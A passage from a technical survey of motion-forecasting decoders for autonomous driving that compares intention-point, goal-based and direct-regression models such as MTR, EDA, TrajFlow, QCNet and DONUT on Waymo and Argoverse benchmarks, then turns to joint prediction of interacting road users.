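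The case for counting MTR as a goal-based method is based on how it is trained. Because each query is responsible for a fixed area, the confidences work like a heatmap with 64 large, irregular cells, and each path is a forecast for an agent that ends in one of those cells. This is the formula given at the start of the discussion of goals, with areas instead of points. *Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions* (2024) also treats MTR this way, calling the static queries an "efficient and effective improvement of goal-based methods". Lin and colleagues sort models by how training picks the correct output, which puts MTR in the same group as TNT, with DenseTNT and HOME as variations. However, that group also includes MultiPath, whose anchors are whole paths.

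MTR works like a regression model with 64 outputs when it makes a forecast, but in training it uses endpoints much as a goal-based model does. The training seems to explain its high scores better, because changing only the rule for picking the query had a large effect on mAP.

### Points that fall off the road

MTR uses the same 64 intention points on a motorway, at a roundabout and in a cul-de-sac, so many of them land in fields, in buildings or on the wrong side of the road. In ControlMTR, Sun and colleagues object that this leaves too few feasible paths. They found that 66% of MTR's 64 paths cross a road edge or a solid double line.

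The decoder could in principle bend these paths back onto the road, but Lin and colleagues point out that training does little to teach it this for unlikely modes. If no car in similar scenes ever ends near a certain point, training lowers the confidence of that point's query in such scenes, but the path loss never corrects the query's path.

Most of these paths don't reach the final output. On Argoverse 2, Han and colleagues found that 92.5% of the trajectories MTR keeps after NMS stay within the drivable area. Sun and colleagues used a different dataset and test, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that low confidence and NMS remove most of the bad paths.

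ControlMTR places its intention points along the lane centrelines on the map. It starts from the agent's lane, searches outwards through the following and adjacent lanes, and spaces the points evenly. Sun and colleagues tested this change alone, before adding the control guidance described earlier. Soft mAP went from 0.4218 to 0.4225 and the miss rate from 13.48% to 13.50%, so the change made almost no difference to accuracy. They didn't report how often paths crossed a boundary at this stage.

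*Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* tests the idea more thoroughly, on a version of MTR with three decoder layers. It matches each vehicle to a lane within 5 m that points within 45° of the vehicle's heading. It then finds every position the vehicle could reach in 8 seconds by a legal route, including lane changes, at up to 15 mph over the speed limit. K-means reduces these positions to 64 points. Vehicles that don't match any lane, such as those deep inside a car park, keep the fixed points; these are about 3% of vehicles in the validation set.

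A road graph leaves out illegal manoeuvres, so the paper also tests a mixture. It pools the fixed points with the new ones, gives the new ones three times the weight, and reduces the pool to 64 again. These are the results for vehicles:

| Points | minFDE at 3 s | minFDE at 8 s | Miss rate at 3 s | Miss rate at 8 s | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.61 m | 2.63 m | 11.2% | 19.8% | 0.454 |
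| From the road graph | 0.66 m | 2.57 m | 13.2% | 16.6% | 0.423 |
| Mixed | 0.61 m | 2.55 m | 11.4% | 19.3% | 0.448 |

The points from the road graph improve forecasts at 8 seconds but worsen them at 3 seconds. The paper's explanation is that a vehicle's current speed and heading largely determine where it will be in 3 seconds, while the road matters more later on. That explains why the points don't help at 3 seconds, but not why they make the forecasts worse.

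Pedestrians and cyclists kept their fixed points in all three models, yet their scores changed. When vehicles used road-graph points, mAP rose from 0.414 to 0.443 for pedestrians and fell from 0.389 to 0.380 for cyclists. With mixed points, it was 0.455 for pedestrians and 0.356 for cyclists. The paper attributes this to the three types of agent sharing one network. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain it, in which case the changes for vehicles, which are no larger, could be partly chance too.

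The paper's analysis of unusual endpoints is more convincing. When a vehicle ended within 1 m of the road graph, the road-graph and mixed versions were both about 20 cm more accurate than the fixed points. Beyond 1.5 m, the road-graph version was the least accurate of the three, while the mixed version remained more accurate than the fixed points up to 3 m. In individual scenes, the fixed and mixed versions predicted an illegal U-turn, a car entering an unmarked car park, and a driver cutting across several lanes into oncoming traffic, all of which the road-graph version missed.

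The paper suggests leaving such manoeuvres to a separate module, so that false alarms don't make the self-driving car brake unnecessarily. But that module would also have to predict them. The mixed points still look like the better choice. They give up most of the improvement in miss rate at 8 seconds, but their endpoint error at that horizon is just as low, and they allow for drivers who break the rules.

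### Points that move during training

EDA (Evolving and Distinct Anchors), by Lin and colleagues, keeps the same initial points but changes which query is responsible for a recording. The first two decoder layers choose that query using the fixed points, as MTR does. Layers three and four use the paths that layer two predicted, and layers five and six use those from layer four. In the example of the car that ends at 27 m, suppose the 20 m query's path has reached 26.8 m by the second layer. That query becomes responsible from the third layer on, so training no longer penalises it for predicting a path that ends close to the recorded endpoint.

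After the first update, EDA compares whole paths instead of endpoints. One query could then specialise in a car going at once and another in a car waiting first, even if both paths end in the same place. NMS on the endpoints would still delete one of these paths.

Letting the points move brings back some of the clustering that fixed points prevent. EDA therefore applies NMS before it picks the responsible query, and the paths that NMS removes count as neither right nor wrong for that recording. Without this step, two nearly identical paths could get opposite labels. The results below are from Waymo's validation set, after training on all the data:

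| Updates to the points | Near-duplicates removed first | minFDE | Miss rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 1.24 m | 13.6% | 0.413 |
| 1 | no | 1.20 m | 12.2% | 0.423 |
| 1 | yes | 1.19 m | 12.0% | 0.428 |
| 2 | no | 1.21 m | 12.3% | 0.421 |
| 2 | yes | 1.17 m | 11.8% | 0.435 |
| 5 | no | 1.24 m | 12.7% | 0.404 |
| 5 | yes | 1.21 m | 12.5% | 0.432 |

A single update accounts for most of the drop in the miss rate. Five updates give the most accurate set of 64 paths, but that is too many because the confidences get worse. Removing near-duplicates first helps more as the number of updates grows, adding 0.005 to mAP with one update and 0.029 with five.

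The mAP column slightly overstates EDA's gain. Lin and colleagues add 5 to the confidence of each agent's top path, 4 to the next, and so on, so that every agent's first choice ranks above every agent's second choice. This helps EDA more than it helps the model with fixed points, which scores higher (0.417) if each agent's six confidences are instead scaled to sum to 1, as in MTR. Against that score, the gain from two updates is about 0.018 instead of 0.023. EDA changes only the training, so it forecasts as fast as MTR.

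EDA achieved more by changing the training rule than ControlMTR and the road-graph method did by moving the starting points. The two changes could be combined by starting EDA from points on the road. According to *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction*, MTR v3, a later version of MTR that won Waymo's 2024 challenge, adopted EDA's approach but still starts from fixed points.

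### What later models kept

Early successors mostly kept the decoder unchanged. *Multi-Granular Transformer for Motion Prediction with LiDAR* (Gan, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) kept the 64 k-means points, the six layers and NMS, but improved the description of the scene. It added lidar features, which can show walls, bushes and traffic cones missing from the map, and represented the map at several levels of detail.

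More recent models have been more selective about where they use fixed points. *Int2Planner* (2025), which uses one model to predict other agents' motion and plan the self-driving car's path, keeps fixed points for the other agents. It spaces the car's own points evenly along the planned route, which is sensible because only the car's own route is known.

LAMP, the June 2026 model by Han and colleagues, keeps MTR's encoder, decoder and 2.5 m NMS, but replaces the intention points with 64 typical trajectories. It learns these with two networks. The first compresses each recorded trajectory into a vector, which is then replaced by the nearest of 64 learned vectors, and the second is trained to reconstruct the trajectory from that learned vector. Each query combines a learned vector with the endpoint of its typical trajectory, so it carries information about shape and timing that an intention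 point lacks.

LAMP kept more of its final trajectories in the drivable area than MTR only when it included the step that selects those matching reachable lanes. The share was 94.2% with this step and 89.8% without it, compared with 92.5% for MTR. LAMP's trajectories that obeyed the road rules also ended an average of 12.6 m apart, compared with 7.8 m for MTR. LAMP takes 36 ms per scene, slightly longer than MTR's 34 ms.

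TrajFlow, from June 2025, goes furthest in the other direction by dropping the intention points. Yan and colleagues, who include MTR's first author, Shaoshuai Shi, keep 64 queries, six decoder layers and NMS. Each query has a learned embedding that isn't tied to a fixed location, and training picks the prediction closest to the ground truth. This rule did badly with many queries in MTR's own tests, but TrajFlow, following EDA, removes near-duplicates before applying it.

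On Waymo's validation set, TrajFlow had a minFDE of 1.18 m and a miss rate of 11.9%, almost the same as EDA's 1.17 m and 11.8%. Its mAP was higher, at 0.454 compared with 0.435. Fixed points therefore don't seem necessary for results at this level, at least when training handles duplicates another way. TrajFlow also generates its paths by flow matching and has an extra ranking loss, so its higher mAP can't be credited to dropping the points.

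The points may still help when data is scarce. With 20% of the training data, TrajFlow missed 17.4% of endpoints and MTR 16.7%, although TrajFlow had the higher mAP. With all the data, TrajFlow missed 11.9% and MTR 13.7%. The two teams may have used different samples and training schedules, so this is only a hint that the points help. Such a benefit would make sense, though, because k-means gives MTR a rough map of where agents end up before training starts, while TrajFlow has to learn this from the recordings.

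## Benchmark comparison with direct trajectory regression

In 2020 and 2021, goal-based decoders clearly outperformed direct regression and other alternatives in comparisons that used the same encoder. As of 2026, most leading models on Argoverse 2 and Waymo use neither goals nor intention points. But a large part of the difference in scores comes from how each model selects its final six trajectories, and designers usually tailor that selection method to one benchmark.

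### How direct models produce trajectories

LaneGCN, from 2020, is a typical early example of direct regression. It cuts lane centrelines into short pieces and links each piece to those before, after and beside it. The network passes information along these links, and between lanes and vehicles, until each vehicle has one feature vector. Six small networks then each turn that vector into a trajectory, and another network scores the results. Training uses the winner-takes-all loss, so the six trajectories differ only because the small networks started from different random weights and each was then trained on the examples where its prediction was best.

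Scene Transformer (2021) forecasts all agents at once in a shared coordinate system. It makes one copy of the scene features for each future, marks each copy with its number, and decodes it into one trajectory per agent. Wayformer (2022) uses attention throughout. One network combines the map, the traffic lights and the tracks, and learned queries extract the trajectories.

Some direct models initially output more than six trajectories. According to Wu and colleagues, Wayformer and MultiPath++ both start with 64 and merge similar ones. MultiPath++ is a borderline case of direct regression because it has anchors, which Abdel Madjid and colleagues describe as supporting "goal-oriented predictions". But those anchors are learned and have no fixed position on the ground.

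QCNet (2023) is the basis for several later models. Its encoder gives every lane and agent its own coordinate frame, and describes each pair by the distance, bearing and difference in heading between them. The features of a lane therefore don't depend on which agent the model is predicting, and QCNet can store features of past observations for the next forecast. The decoder has six learned queries and works in two rounds:

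1. Each query gathers features from the agent's past, the map and the other agents, and proposes a trajectory. It does this one segment at a time, gathering features again before each segment.
2. The network encodes each proposed trajectory as a new query, gathers features once more, and outputs a correction to every position, along with a probability for the trajectory.

In the second round, the proposals serve as anchors, as in MultiPath, but the network generates them for each scene. For example, if a proposed right turn ends 3 m to the side of its lane, the second round can shift it back toward the lane.

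### What each family promises

The main argument for goal-based prediction is that it covers unlikely maneuvers. A dense set of candidate goals includes points on the left-hand road even if a left turn is unlikely, so the left turn gets a score, whereas a direct model may predict no trajectory there. Knoche and colleagues show a scene in which a model trained with winner-takes-all put all its trajectories on going straight and turning right, which were much more likely than turning left.

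Goal scores are also easier to interpret. The probability that a car ends up on the left-hand road is the sum of the probabilities of the candidate goals on that road. A direct model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, and it may split the probability of one manoeuvre among several that are nearly identical.

Direct regression models can predict a trajectory to any location, including a car park that isn't on the map, and they don't have to score thousands of points. Shi and colleagues argue that goal-based models lose accuracy with few candidate goals and need much more computation and memory with many.

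Zhou and colleagues see problems with both anchor-free and anchor-based prediction. Without anchors, only learned parameters distinguish one output from another, and winner-takes-all training makes that distinction unstable, which encourages duplicates. Anchors are more stable, but it is hard to find a few that suit every scene, so designers use many and need a step like NMS to thin them out.

Direct models may also adapt better to a new forecasting task. Most of the intention points MTR uses for an 8-second forecast would be too far away to reach in 3 seconds, so a shorter horizon needs a new set. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) describes a direct model that avoids this need by building its forecast from 1.5-second segments. The model represents each segment by 24 learned numbers, predicts them from the numbers for earlier segments, and converts them into positions. Two segments give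 a 3-second forecast and four give a 6-second one.

They trained four direct models on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Argoverse 1 without further training:

| Model | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| MoCAR | 1.24 m | 11% |
| QCNet | 1.55 m | 19% |
| DONUT | 1.58 m | 19% |
| DeMo | 2.03 m | 25% |

DeMo and MoCAR have the same minFDE on Argoverse 2 itself, so adapting well depends more on the particular design than on the use of direct regression. The test also included no goal-based model.

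### Tests with the same encoder

Scores from different papers depend on the encoder as well as the decoder, so the most useful tests change only the decoder. Zhao and colleagues put TNT's encoder in the earlier models MultiPath, which uses fixed template paths, and DESIRE, which draws random samples from a CVAE and ranks them. On Argoverse 1, minFDE was 1.29 m for TNT, 1.68 m for MultiPath and 1.77 m for DESIRE. This is good evidence that goals work better than templates or random samples, but neither earlier model is a plain direct regressor.

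Gu and colleagues tested that case with DenseTNT's encoder. Regressing six trajectories directly, with winner-takes-all training, gave a miss rate of 13.3% and a minFDE of 1.25 m. DenseTNT's goal set predictor had a lower miss rate but a higher minFDE when tuned for miss rate (7.0% and 1.37 m), and improved on both when tuned for minFDE (9.7% and 1.05 m). Tuning for one metric can't explain an improvement in both, so the design itself helped here. The regressor in HOME's test did about as badly as this one.

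Both regressors were simple, however, and had nothing like QCNet's second round.

MTR provides a test with a stronger decoder. Its six-query variant, MTR-e2e, needs no NMS. Two later models, RMP-YOLO and IMPACT, also have versions with and without NMS. In the table, "six" means the model outputs six trajectories directly, and "NMS" means it selects six from a larger set.

| Model | mAP, six | mAP, NMS | Miss rate, six | Miss rate, NMS | minFDE, six | minFDE, NMS |
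|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.325 | 0.416 | 12.3% | 13.7% | 1.04 m | 1.23 m |
| RMP-YOLO | 0.344 | 0.452 | 13.5% | 11.6% | 1.09 m | 1.17 m |
| IMPACT | 0.425 | 0.461 | 12.7% | 11.4% | 1.05 m | 1.15 m |

Shi and colleagues report the MTR figures on Waymo's validation set, and Knoche and colleagues list the others on Waymo's test set. MTR-e2e also has a lower minADE than MTR, at 0.516 m against 0.605 m.

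In all three comparisons, selecting from a larger set gives better mAP, while training six outputs directly gives better minFDE. Miss rate has no such pattern. MTR misses more often than its six-query variant, even though its 64 intention points should cover more futures than six queries can. A model can lose that coverage when it cuts its candidates to six.

Shi and colleagues also pooled the trajectories of MTR and MTR-e2e and applied NMS. The combination had an mAP of 0.432, higher than either model alone, and a miss rate of 12.4%. But its minFDE of 1.15 m was still much worse than MTR-e2e's.

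### Choosing the six again

Knoche and colleagues tested how much of this comes from the selection step by keeping the trained models and replacing that step. Their method draws 3,000 sample endpoints from the model's predicted distribution. To minimise distance, it starts with six random endpoints and moves them by gradient descent until the average distance from a sample to the nearest of the six stops falling. To maximise mAP, it puts a Waymo hit window around every sample, picks the sample inside the most windows, removes those windows, and repeats.

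This differs slightly from HOME's greedy rule, which counts the possible endpoints that a window around the prediction would cover. The two are the same for circles of fixed size but differ for Waymo's rectangles, because the rectangle at each possible endpoint points in the direction the agent would be heading there.

They applied the method to MTR and to DONUT, a direct model trained with its original distance-based loss. These are the results on Waymo's validation set:

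| Model | mAP, own selection | mAP, reselected | minFDE, own selection | minFDE, reselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.415 | 0.480 | 1.24 m | 1.06 m |
| DONUT | 0.300 | 0.474 | 1.05 m | 1.08 m |

When each model uses its own selection method, MTR has a much better mAP and DONUT has a much better minFDE. With the same selection method, they are almost level on both metrics. This shows that most of the gap between these two models came from fitting the output to a metric. It doesn't prove that their decoders are equally good, because their encoders also differ.

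The reselected results have a serious limitation for driving. The method picks endpoints at 3, 5 and 8 seconds separately and pairs them by rank, so the most likely endpoint at 3 seconds goes with the most likely one at 8 seconds. The two may belong to different manoeuvres, and the positions in between are undefined. Each mAP value also comes from a different set of six than the minFDE value beside it. Knoche and colleagues say they designed the method for evaluation, not for use in a car.

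Selecting for distance also doesn't work for every model. For one version of QCNet, it raised minFDE from 1.34 to 2.96 m. The reported explanation is the shape of QCNet's uncertainty, which stays aligned with the agent's last observed heading. When a car turns, the direction along the road changes, so the model has to widen its uncertainty in every direction to compensate. This problem is unrelated to whether a model uses goals.

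QCNet's results on Waymo are also puzzling. Zhou and colleagues report an mAP of 0.445 for it on the validation set, with a miss rate of 12.5% and a minFDE of 1.02 m. It would beat MTR++, the successor to MTR, on all three scores (0.438, 13.4% and 1.21 m), without intention points or NMS. Yet when Knoche and colleagues trained QCNet with three different losses, its own six trajectories never had an mAP above 0.292. The difference between these two versions of QCNet is larger than that between MTR and MTR-e2e. The cause may be how each team trained the confidences, since mAP depends so heavily on them. Either way, a single mAP figure is weak evidence about the design of a model that its developers didn't train on Waymo.

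### ModeSeq

ModeSeq keeps QCNet's encoder and generates its six trajectories in order, as described earlier. Zhou and colleagues changed the decoder and the training rule one at a time:

| Trajectories generated | Output that training corrects | Soft mAP | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | The closest | 0.410 | 15.4% | 1.17 m |
| In order | The closest | 0.414 | 15.0% | 1.15 m |
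| In order | The earliest match | 0.423 | 14.6% | 1.19 m |

Generating the trajectories in order slightly improves all three scores, so this gain comes from the design. The new training rule improves soft mAP and the miss rate but worsens minFDE, as expected from a rule fitted to the metric. Knoche and colleagues point out that ModeSeq counts a trajectory as a match exactly when Waymo would count it as a hit.

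Between decoder layers, ModeSeq also sorts its trajectories by confidence, so that the next layer starts with the most likely one. Without this step, soft mAP fell from 0.423 to 0.411 and minFDE rose from 1.19 to 1.24 m.

The order is most useful when a model may output only a few trajectories. With three trajectories, ModeSeq had a soft mAP of 0.451, while QCNet had 0.421 with three and 0.451 with six. Their miss rates with three were nearly equal, at 19.7% for ModeSeq and 20.1% for QCNet, so ModeSeq's advantage was mainly in its confidence scores.

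Wu and colleagues found that Wayformer, like MTR-e2e, does better when trained to output five trajectories than when it merges 64 into five. On Waymo's data, training it to output five reduced its minFDE from 4.97 m to 3.71 m and its miss rate from 75.7% to 62.4%.

### Leaderboards up to 2024

DenseTNT won Waymo's 2021 challenge, which ranked entries by mAP, with a score of 0.328 compared with 0.279 for Scene Transformer. But its minADE was far worse (1.04 m against 0.61 m), and so was its minFDE (1.55 m against 1.21 m). These figures are from Shi and colleagues, who also report nearly equal miss rates of 15.7% for DenseTNT and 15.6% for Scene Transformer. Gu and colleagues report 17.8% in their DenseTNT paper, which would make its miss rate clearly worse too.

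Poor goals probably explain only part of DenseTNT's large minADE. Scene Transformer's minADE is about half its minFDE. With the same ratio, DenseTNT's minADE would have been 0.78 m, so more than half of the 0.43 m gap seems to come from positions before the endpoint, which points to trajectory completion. But the two models also had different encoders, and the leaderboard results can't separate the two effects.

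A year later, the intention-point model MTR and the direct model MultiPath++ performed similarly. MTR had a slightly higher mAP (0.413 against 0.409), but MultiPath++ had a lower minFDE (1.16 m against 1.22 m). The comparison is weak evidence about either design because the MultiPath++ entry combined several models, while the MTR entry was a single model.

For Argoverse 1, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Motion Forecasting in Continuous Driving*, list these results on the validation set:

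| Model | Uses goals | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | no | 0.71 m | 1.08 m | – |
| DenseTNT | yes | 0.73 m | 1.05 m | 10% |
| HiVT | no | 0.66 m | 0.96 m | 9% |
| RealMotion | no | 0.61 m | 0.91 m | 7% |
| HPNet | no | 0.64 m | 0.87 m | 7% |

LaneGCN regresses trajectories directly, as Gu and colleagues' baseline did, but its minFDE is 1.08 m instead of 1.25 m. A different encoder and training set-up therefore reduced minFDE by 0.17 m, nearly as much as the 0.20 m reduction that DenseTNT gained from using goals.

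The DenseTNT row shows the version tuned for distance. The version tuned to reduce misses had a miss rate of 7.0%, and HOME had 6.8%. These goal-based models from 2021 missed no more often than the best direct models of 2024, even though their minFDE was 0.4 to 0.5 m higher. The 2024 models' better encoders should have lowered their miss rate too, so this is a good sign that choosing goals to cover the heatmap reduces misses at 3 seconds.

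### Argoverse 2 in 2026

The table below gives published test-set results for single models, as of October 2026. The figures for DONUT, MoCAR, DeMo, QCNet and MTR come from Xu and colleagues, those for SEAM, MTR++ and GANet from Prutsch and colleagues, and those for ModeSeq from Zhou and colleagues. THOMAS, a later heatmap model from the group behind HOME, is in the 2024 comparison by Song and colleagues. The official leaderboard also accepts ensembles and unpublished models, so its top entry may differ from the table's.

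| Model | Goals or intention points | minFDE | Miss rate | Brier-minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DONUT | neither | 1.16 m | 14% | 1.79 |
| MoCAR | neither | 1.17 m | 13% | 1.83 |
| DeMo | neither | 1.17 m | 13% | 1.84 |
| SEAM | endpoints of its last forecast | 1.24 m | 15% | 1.84 |
| ModeSeq | neither | 1.26 m | 14% | 1.87 |
| MTR++ | intention points | 1.37 m | 14% | 1.88 |
| QCNet | neither | 1.29 m | 16% | 1.91 |
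| GANet | goal areas | 1.34 m | 17% | 1.96 |
| MTR | intention points | 1.44 m | 15% | 1.98 |
| THOMAS | goal heatmap | 1.51 m | 20% | 2.16 |

The top three models all regress trajectories directly. DeMo uses one group of queries for the possible directions and another for how the agent's motion develops over time, then combines them. DONUT extends the past trajectory into the future one segment at a time. For each segment, it proposes positions, refines them, and updates the nearby lanes and agents before going on to the next. MoCAR also works in segments but skips the refinement.

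Models with intention points do relatively better on miss rate than on minFDE. MTR++ has the same miss rate as DONUT, although its minFDE is 0.21 m higher. MTR has a slightly lower miss rate than QCNet, but its minFDE is 0.15 m higher. This is probably because non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the predictions of MTR and MTR++ apart.

The MTR models also seem to assign better probabilities. The probability penalty in Brier-minFDE is 0.51 for MTR++ and 0.54 for MTR, and between 0.60 and 0.67 for every other model in the table. DeMo's 0.67 is close to the 0.69 that six equal probabilities would give. These differences fit the claim that intention points make confidences more meaningful, but near-duplicates among DeMo's trajectories could also explain its penalty. The MTR models may also have been ensembles in this test, since Zhou and colleagues list the same scores as ensemble results.

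Averages like these mostly reflect cars that go fairly straight. Xu and colleagues separated out the 3,007 validation cases in which the agent's heading changes by at least 45°:

| Model | minFDE, large turns | Miss rate, large turns | minFDE, others | Miss rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 2.37 m | 36% | 1.10 m | 13% |
| DONUT | 2.01 m | 31% | 1.07 m | 12% |
| MoCAR | 1.99 m | 28% | 1.07 m | 12% |

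Even the best of these models misses more than a quarter of large turns. The three perform almost equally on the other cases, so most of the progress since QCNet has been on large turns. If goal-based models still have an advantage in coverage, it should appear on these turns, but the comparison includes only direct regression models.

None of these results shows how a dense-goal model like DenseTNT would perform with a 2026 encoder. GANet and THOMAS date from 2022 or earlier, so their low rankings may be due as much to their age as to their use of goals.

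### Waymo in 2026

Knoche and colleagues published a comparison on Waymo's test set in July 2026. It leaves out models that use lidar or extra training data. These are the single models whose starting points are clear:

| Model | Goals or intention points | Soft mAP | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DONUT-NLL, selected for mAP | neither | 0.502 | 9.0% | 1.33 m |
| TrajFlow | neither | 0.471 | 11.6% | 1.17 m |
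| EDA | intention points that move in training | 0.451 | 11.7% | 1.17 m |
| ModeSeq | neither | 0.449 | 12.4% | 1.08 m |
| DriveGPT | neither | 0.380 | 12.4% | 1.06 m |
| DONUT-NLL, selected for distance | neither | 0.165 | 12.0% | 1.03 m |

DONUT-NLL trains DONUT with a loss that raises the probability the model as a whole gives to the recorded position at each time step, whereas DONUT's original loss corrects only the closest trajectory. On the validation set, this change and a more flexible shape for the uncertainty raised the reselected mAP from 0.474 to 0.507. The selection method was the same, so the gain comes from a better forecast.

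The first and last rows use the same trained network. Changing only the selection takes it from the highest soft mAP and minFDE in the table to the lowest of both. The differences between families on this benchmark are all much smaller.

DONUT-NLL's entries are sets of endpoints without continuous paths, so they aren't quite comparable with the rest. Among single models that output ordinary trajectories, IMPACT has the highest soft mAP, at 0.472, just ahead of TrajFlow. IMPACT uses NMS, but Knoche and colleagues don't say whether its queries start from fixed points. MTR v3 reaches 0.497 with lidar and several models combined, according to Zhou and colleagues, so intention points remain competitive on this benchmark.

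Older Waymo mAP scores aren't exactly comparable with current ones because Waymo changed how it sorts agents into behaviour buckets when it opened the 2024 leaderboard, though it describes the effect as marginal. Waymo ranks entries by soft mAP, which encourages designers to keep NMS or something like it, while Argoverse 2 ranks them by Brier-minFDE, which encourages designers to train six outputs directly. Each approach is therefore popular on its own leaderboard partly because of the ranking rule.

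### Speed and memory

Direct regression was supposed to be cheaper because it avoids scoring thousands of candidates. But the direct models that lead in 2026 spend much of their time on refinement or on generating segments one after another. Xu and colleagues timed three of them on an Nvidia RTX 4090, one scene at a time:

| Model | Time per scene | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 36 ms | 7.7 million |
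| MoCAR, 1.5-second segments | 67 ms | 6.3 million |
| MoCAR, 1-second segments | 98 ms | 6.3 million |
| DONUT, 1-second segments | 127 ms | 9.0 million |

Longer segments save time because the model needs fewer steps, and MoCAR's accuracy stayed about the same. With 3-second segments, its minFDE on the validation set rose from 1.17 to 1.20 m.

DONUT takes 91 ms longer to run than QCNet. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.3 m in that time, while DONUT's minFDE is only 0.13 m lower. Prutsch and colleagues argue that such small gains in accuracy are worthless in practice if they increase latency. This slightly overstates the problem, because a planner that knows how old a forecast is can skip the part that has already elapsed. However, the forecast still won't reflect anything that happened while the model was running, such as another car starting to brake.

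Times from different papers are hard to compare. QCNet took 36 ms in this test, 69 ms in the one by Zhou and colleagues and 118 ms on the older processor that Prutsch and colleagues used. In Zhou and colleagues' test, ModeSeq took 143 ms, about twice as long as QCNet, but only 86 ms for three trajectories, presumably because it generates them one after another. Han and colleagues measured 34 ms for MTR, which is similar to QCNet's best time, so using 64 intention points doesn't seem to make a model slow.

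There is less evidence on memory, since most papers report the number of parameters instead. Parameter counts don't predict speed well (DONUT has only 17% more parameters than QCNet but takes three and a half times as long), and they don't include the memory a model needs for a large map. The encoder may affect that memory more than the choice between goals and regression does. In Shi and colleagues' tests, MTR ran out of memory at 768 map polylines when every lane and agent attended to every other, but it could handle 1,024 when attention was limited to near neighbours.

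## Predicting the destinations of several road users together

The leaderboards compared so far score each agent on its own. This approach, called marginal prediction, is popular because it needs less computing and is easier to score, according to *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*. Joint prediction forecasts combinations of futures for several agents. It is harder because good separate forecasts for two cars don't necessarily make a good forecast for the pair.

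### Why separate forecasts don't combine

Suppose cars A and B are approaching the same crossing from different roads. A model that looks at each car separately gives A a probability of 0.6 of going in the next few seconds, and B a probability of 0.5. Multiplying them gives these probabilities for the pair:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A waits | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each driver would yield to the other, so a probability of 0.30 is far too high for both going. The 0.20 for both waiting is probably also too high, since a driver who sees the other car waiting will usually go.

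No other way of combining these two forecasts would fully fix the problem. If the cars never go together, their separate probabilities of going can't add up to more than 1, but here they add up to 1.1. Any combination must therefore give a probability of at least 0.1 to both cars going, so at least one of the separate forecasts is wrong.

If B's probability of going first is 0.4 instead, the forecasts are compatible because either A goes first (0.6) or B does (0.4). But multiplying them still gives 0.24 to both going and 0.24 to both waiting, so nearly half the probability falls on futures that won't happen. The correct pair probabilities and the multiplied ones both imply 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the separate forecasts alone aren't enough to determine the correct pair probabilities.

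Marginal scores don't reveal this problem. Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues (2021), in *THOMAS*, set the two kinds of endpoint error side by side. For A agents and K predictions, they are

$$\text{marginal} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a}\min_k \lVert p_k^a-\hat p^a\rVert, \qquad \text{joint} = \min_k \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a}\lVert p_k^a-\hat p^a\rVert,$$

where p is a predicted endpoint and p̂ the true one. The marginal score picks the best prediction for each agent separately, while the joint score has to use the same k for everyone. Suppose a model predicts two scenes, one with both cars going and one with both waiting, and the two endpoints for each car are 20 m apart. If A goes and B waits, the marginal error is zero, but the joint error is 10 m because each scene is wrong about one car.

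Waymo's interactive benchmark scores pairs of interacting agents jointly. A model may output six joint futures over 8 seconds, and each counts as a hit only if both agents are inside their windows.

### The number of combinations

If each agent has six possible goals, two agents have 36 combinations, three have 216, and ten have about 60 million. *M2I* identifies this exponential growth as the main difficulty of joint prediction. AIR2, an extension of MultiPath, assigns a probability to every pair of anchor trajectories for two agents. Gilles and colleagues consider this approach impractical for a car that may have more than ten agents around it.

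Shi and colleagues use MTR, the intention-point model, to predict six trajectories for each of the two agents, then multiply the confidences for all 36 pairs and keep the six pairs with the highest products. This avoids learning pair probabilities. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the products are 0.36 for A going first, 0.24 for both going, 0.24 for both waiting, and 0.16 for B going first. If the model could output only two pairs, it would include one that won't happen and leave out B going first, which is 40% likely. The same can happen with six pairs if the model predicts each manoeuvre at several speeds.

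On Waymo's interactive test set, MTR had an mAP of 0.204 and a miss rate of 44.1%. Its miss rate for single agents on the standard test set was 13.5%. If the two agents' misses were independent, at least one of the 36 pairs of predicted trajectories would be right for both agents about 75% of the time, giving a miss rate of about 25%. The actual rate is probably higher because the interactive scenes are harder and only six of the 36 pairs are kept.

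### Predicting one agent, then the other's reaction

M2I gives the two agents different roles. The influencer behaves as if the other agent weren't there, and the reactor responds to it. The model first predicts which agent has which role. It then forecasts the influencer with an ordinary marginal predictor, and forecasts the reactor once for each of the influencer's possible trajectories:

$$p(y_I, y_R \mid x) = p(y_I \mid x)\;p(y_R \mid y_I, x),$$

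where y is a trajectory, I and R stand for influencer and reactor, and x is the scene. If A is the influencer, it goes with probability 0.6. B then waits if A goes and goes if A waits, which gives the correct 0.6 and 0.4, with nothing on the other two combinations.

The formula is exact whichever agent comes first, but the assumption that the influencer ignores the reactor is weak. When two cars edge forward on a narrow street, each reacts to the other, so neither fits the role of influencer.

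M2I, which explicitly models reactions, had an mAP of 0.124 and a miss rate of 55.4% on the interactive test set. MTR, which uses plain multiplication, had a much higher mAP of 0.204. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that modelling reactions is useless. But accurate forecasts of each agent, with good confidences, clearly mattered a great deal.

*Conditional Goal-oriented Trajectory Prediction for Interacting Vehicles with Vectorized Representation* (2022) applies the same idea to goals. It uses M2I's relation predictor to order the two vehicles, then predicts the second vehicle's goal from the first one's. A goal is a compact input for the second prediction, but it doesn't include timing. The car at the stop line had the same goal whether it went immediately or waited, but a driver on the crossing road would need to react differently in each case.

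*FJMP* (2023) extends the two roles to any number of agents. It draws an arrow from each influencer to its reactor and predicts the agents in the order of the arrows. This works only if the arrows never form a loop, so the method removes arrows where necessary. At a four-way stop, for example, A may influence B, B may influence C, and C may influence A, so the model has to ignore one of these relations.

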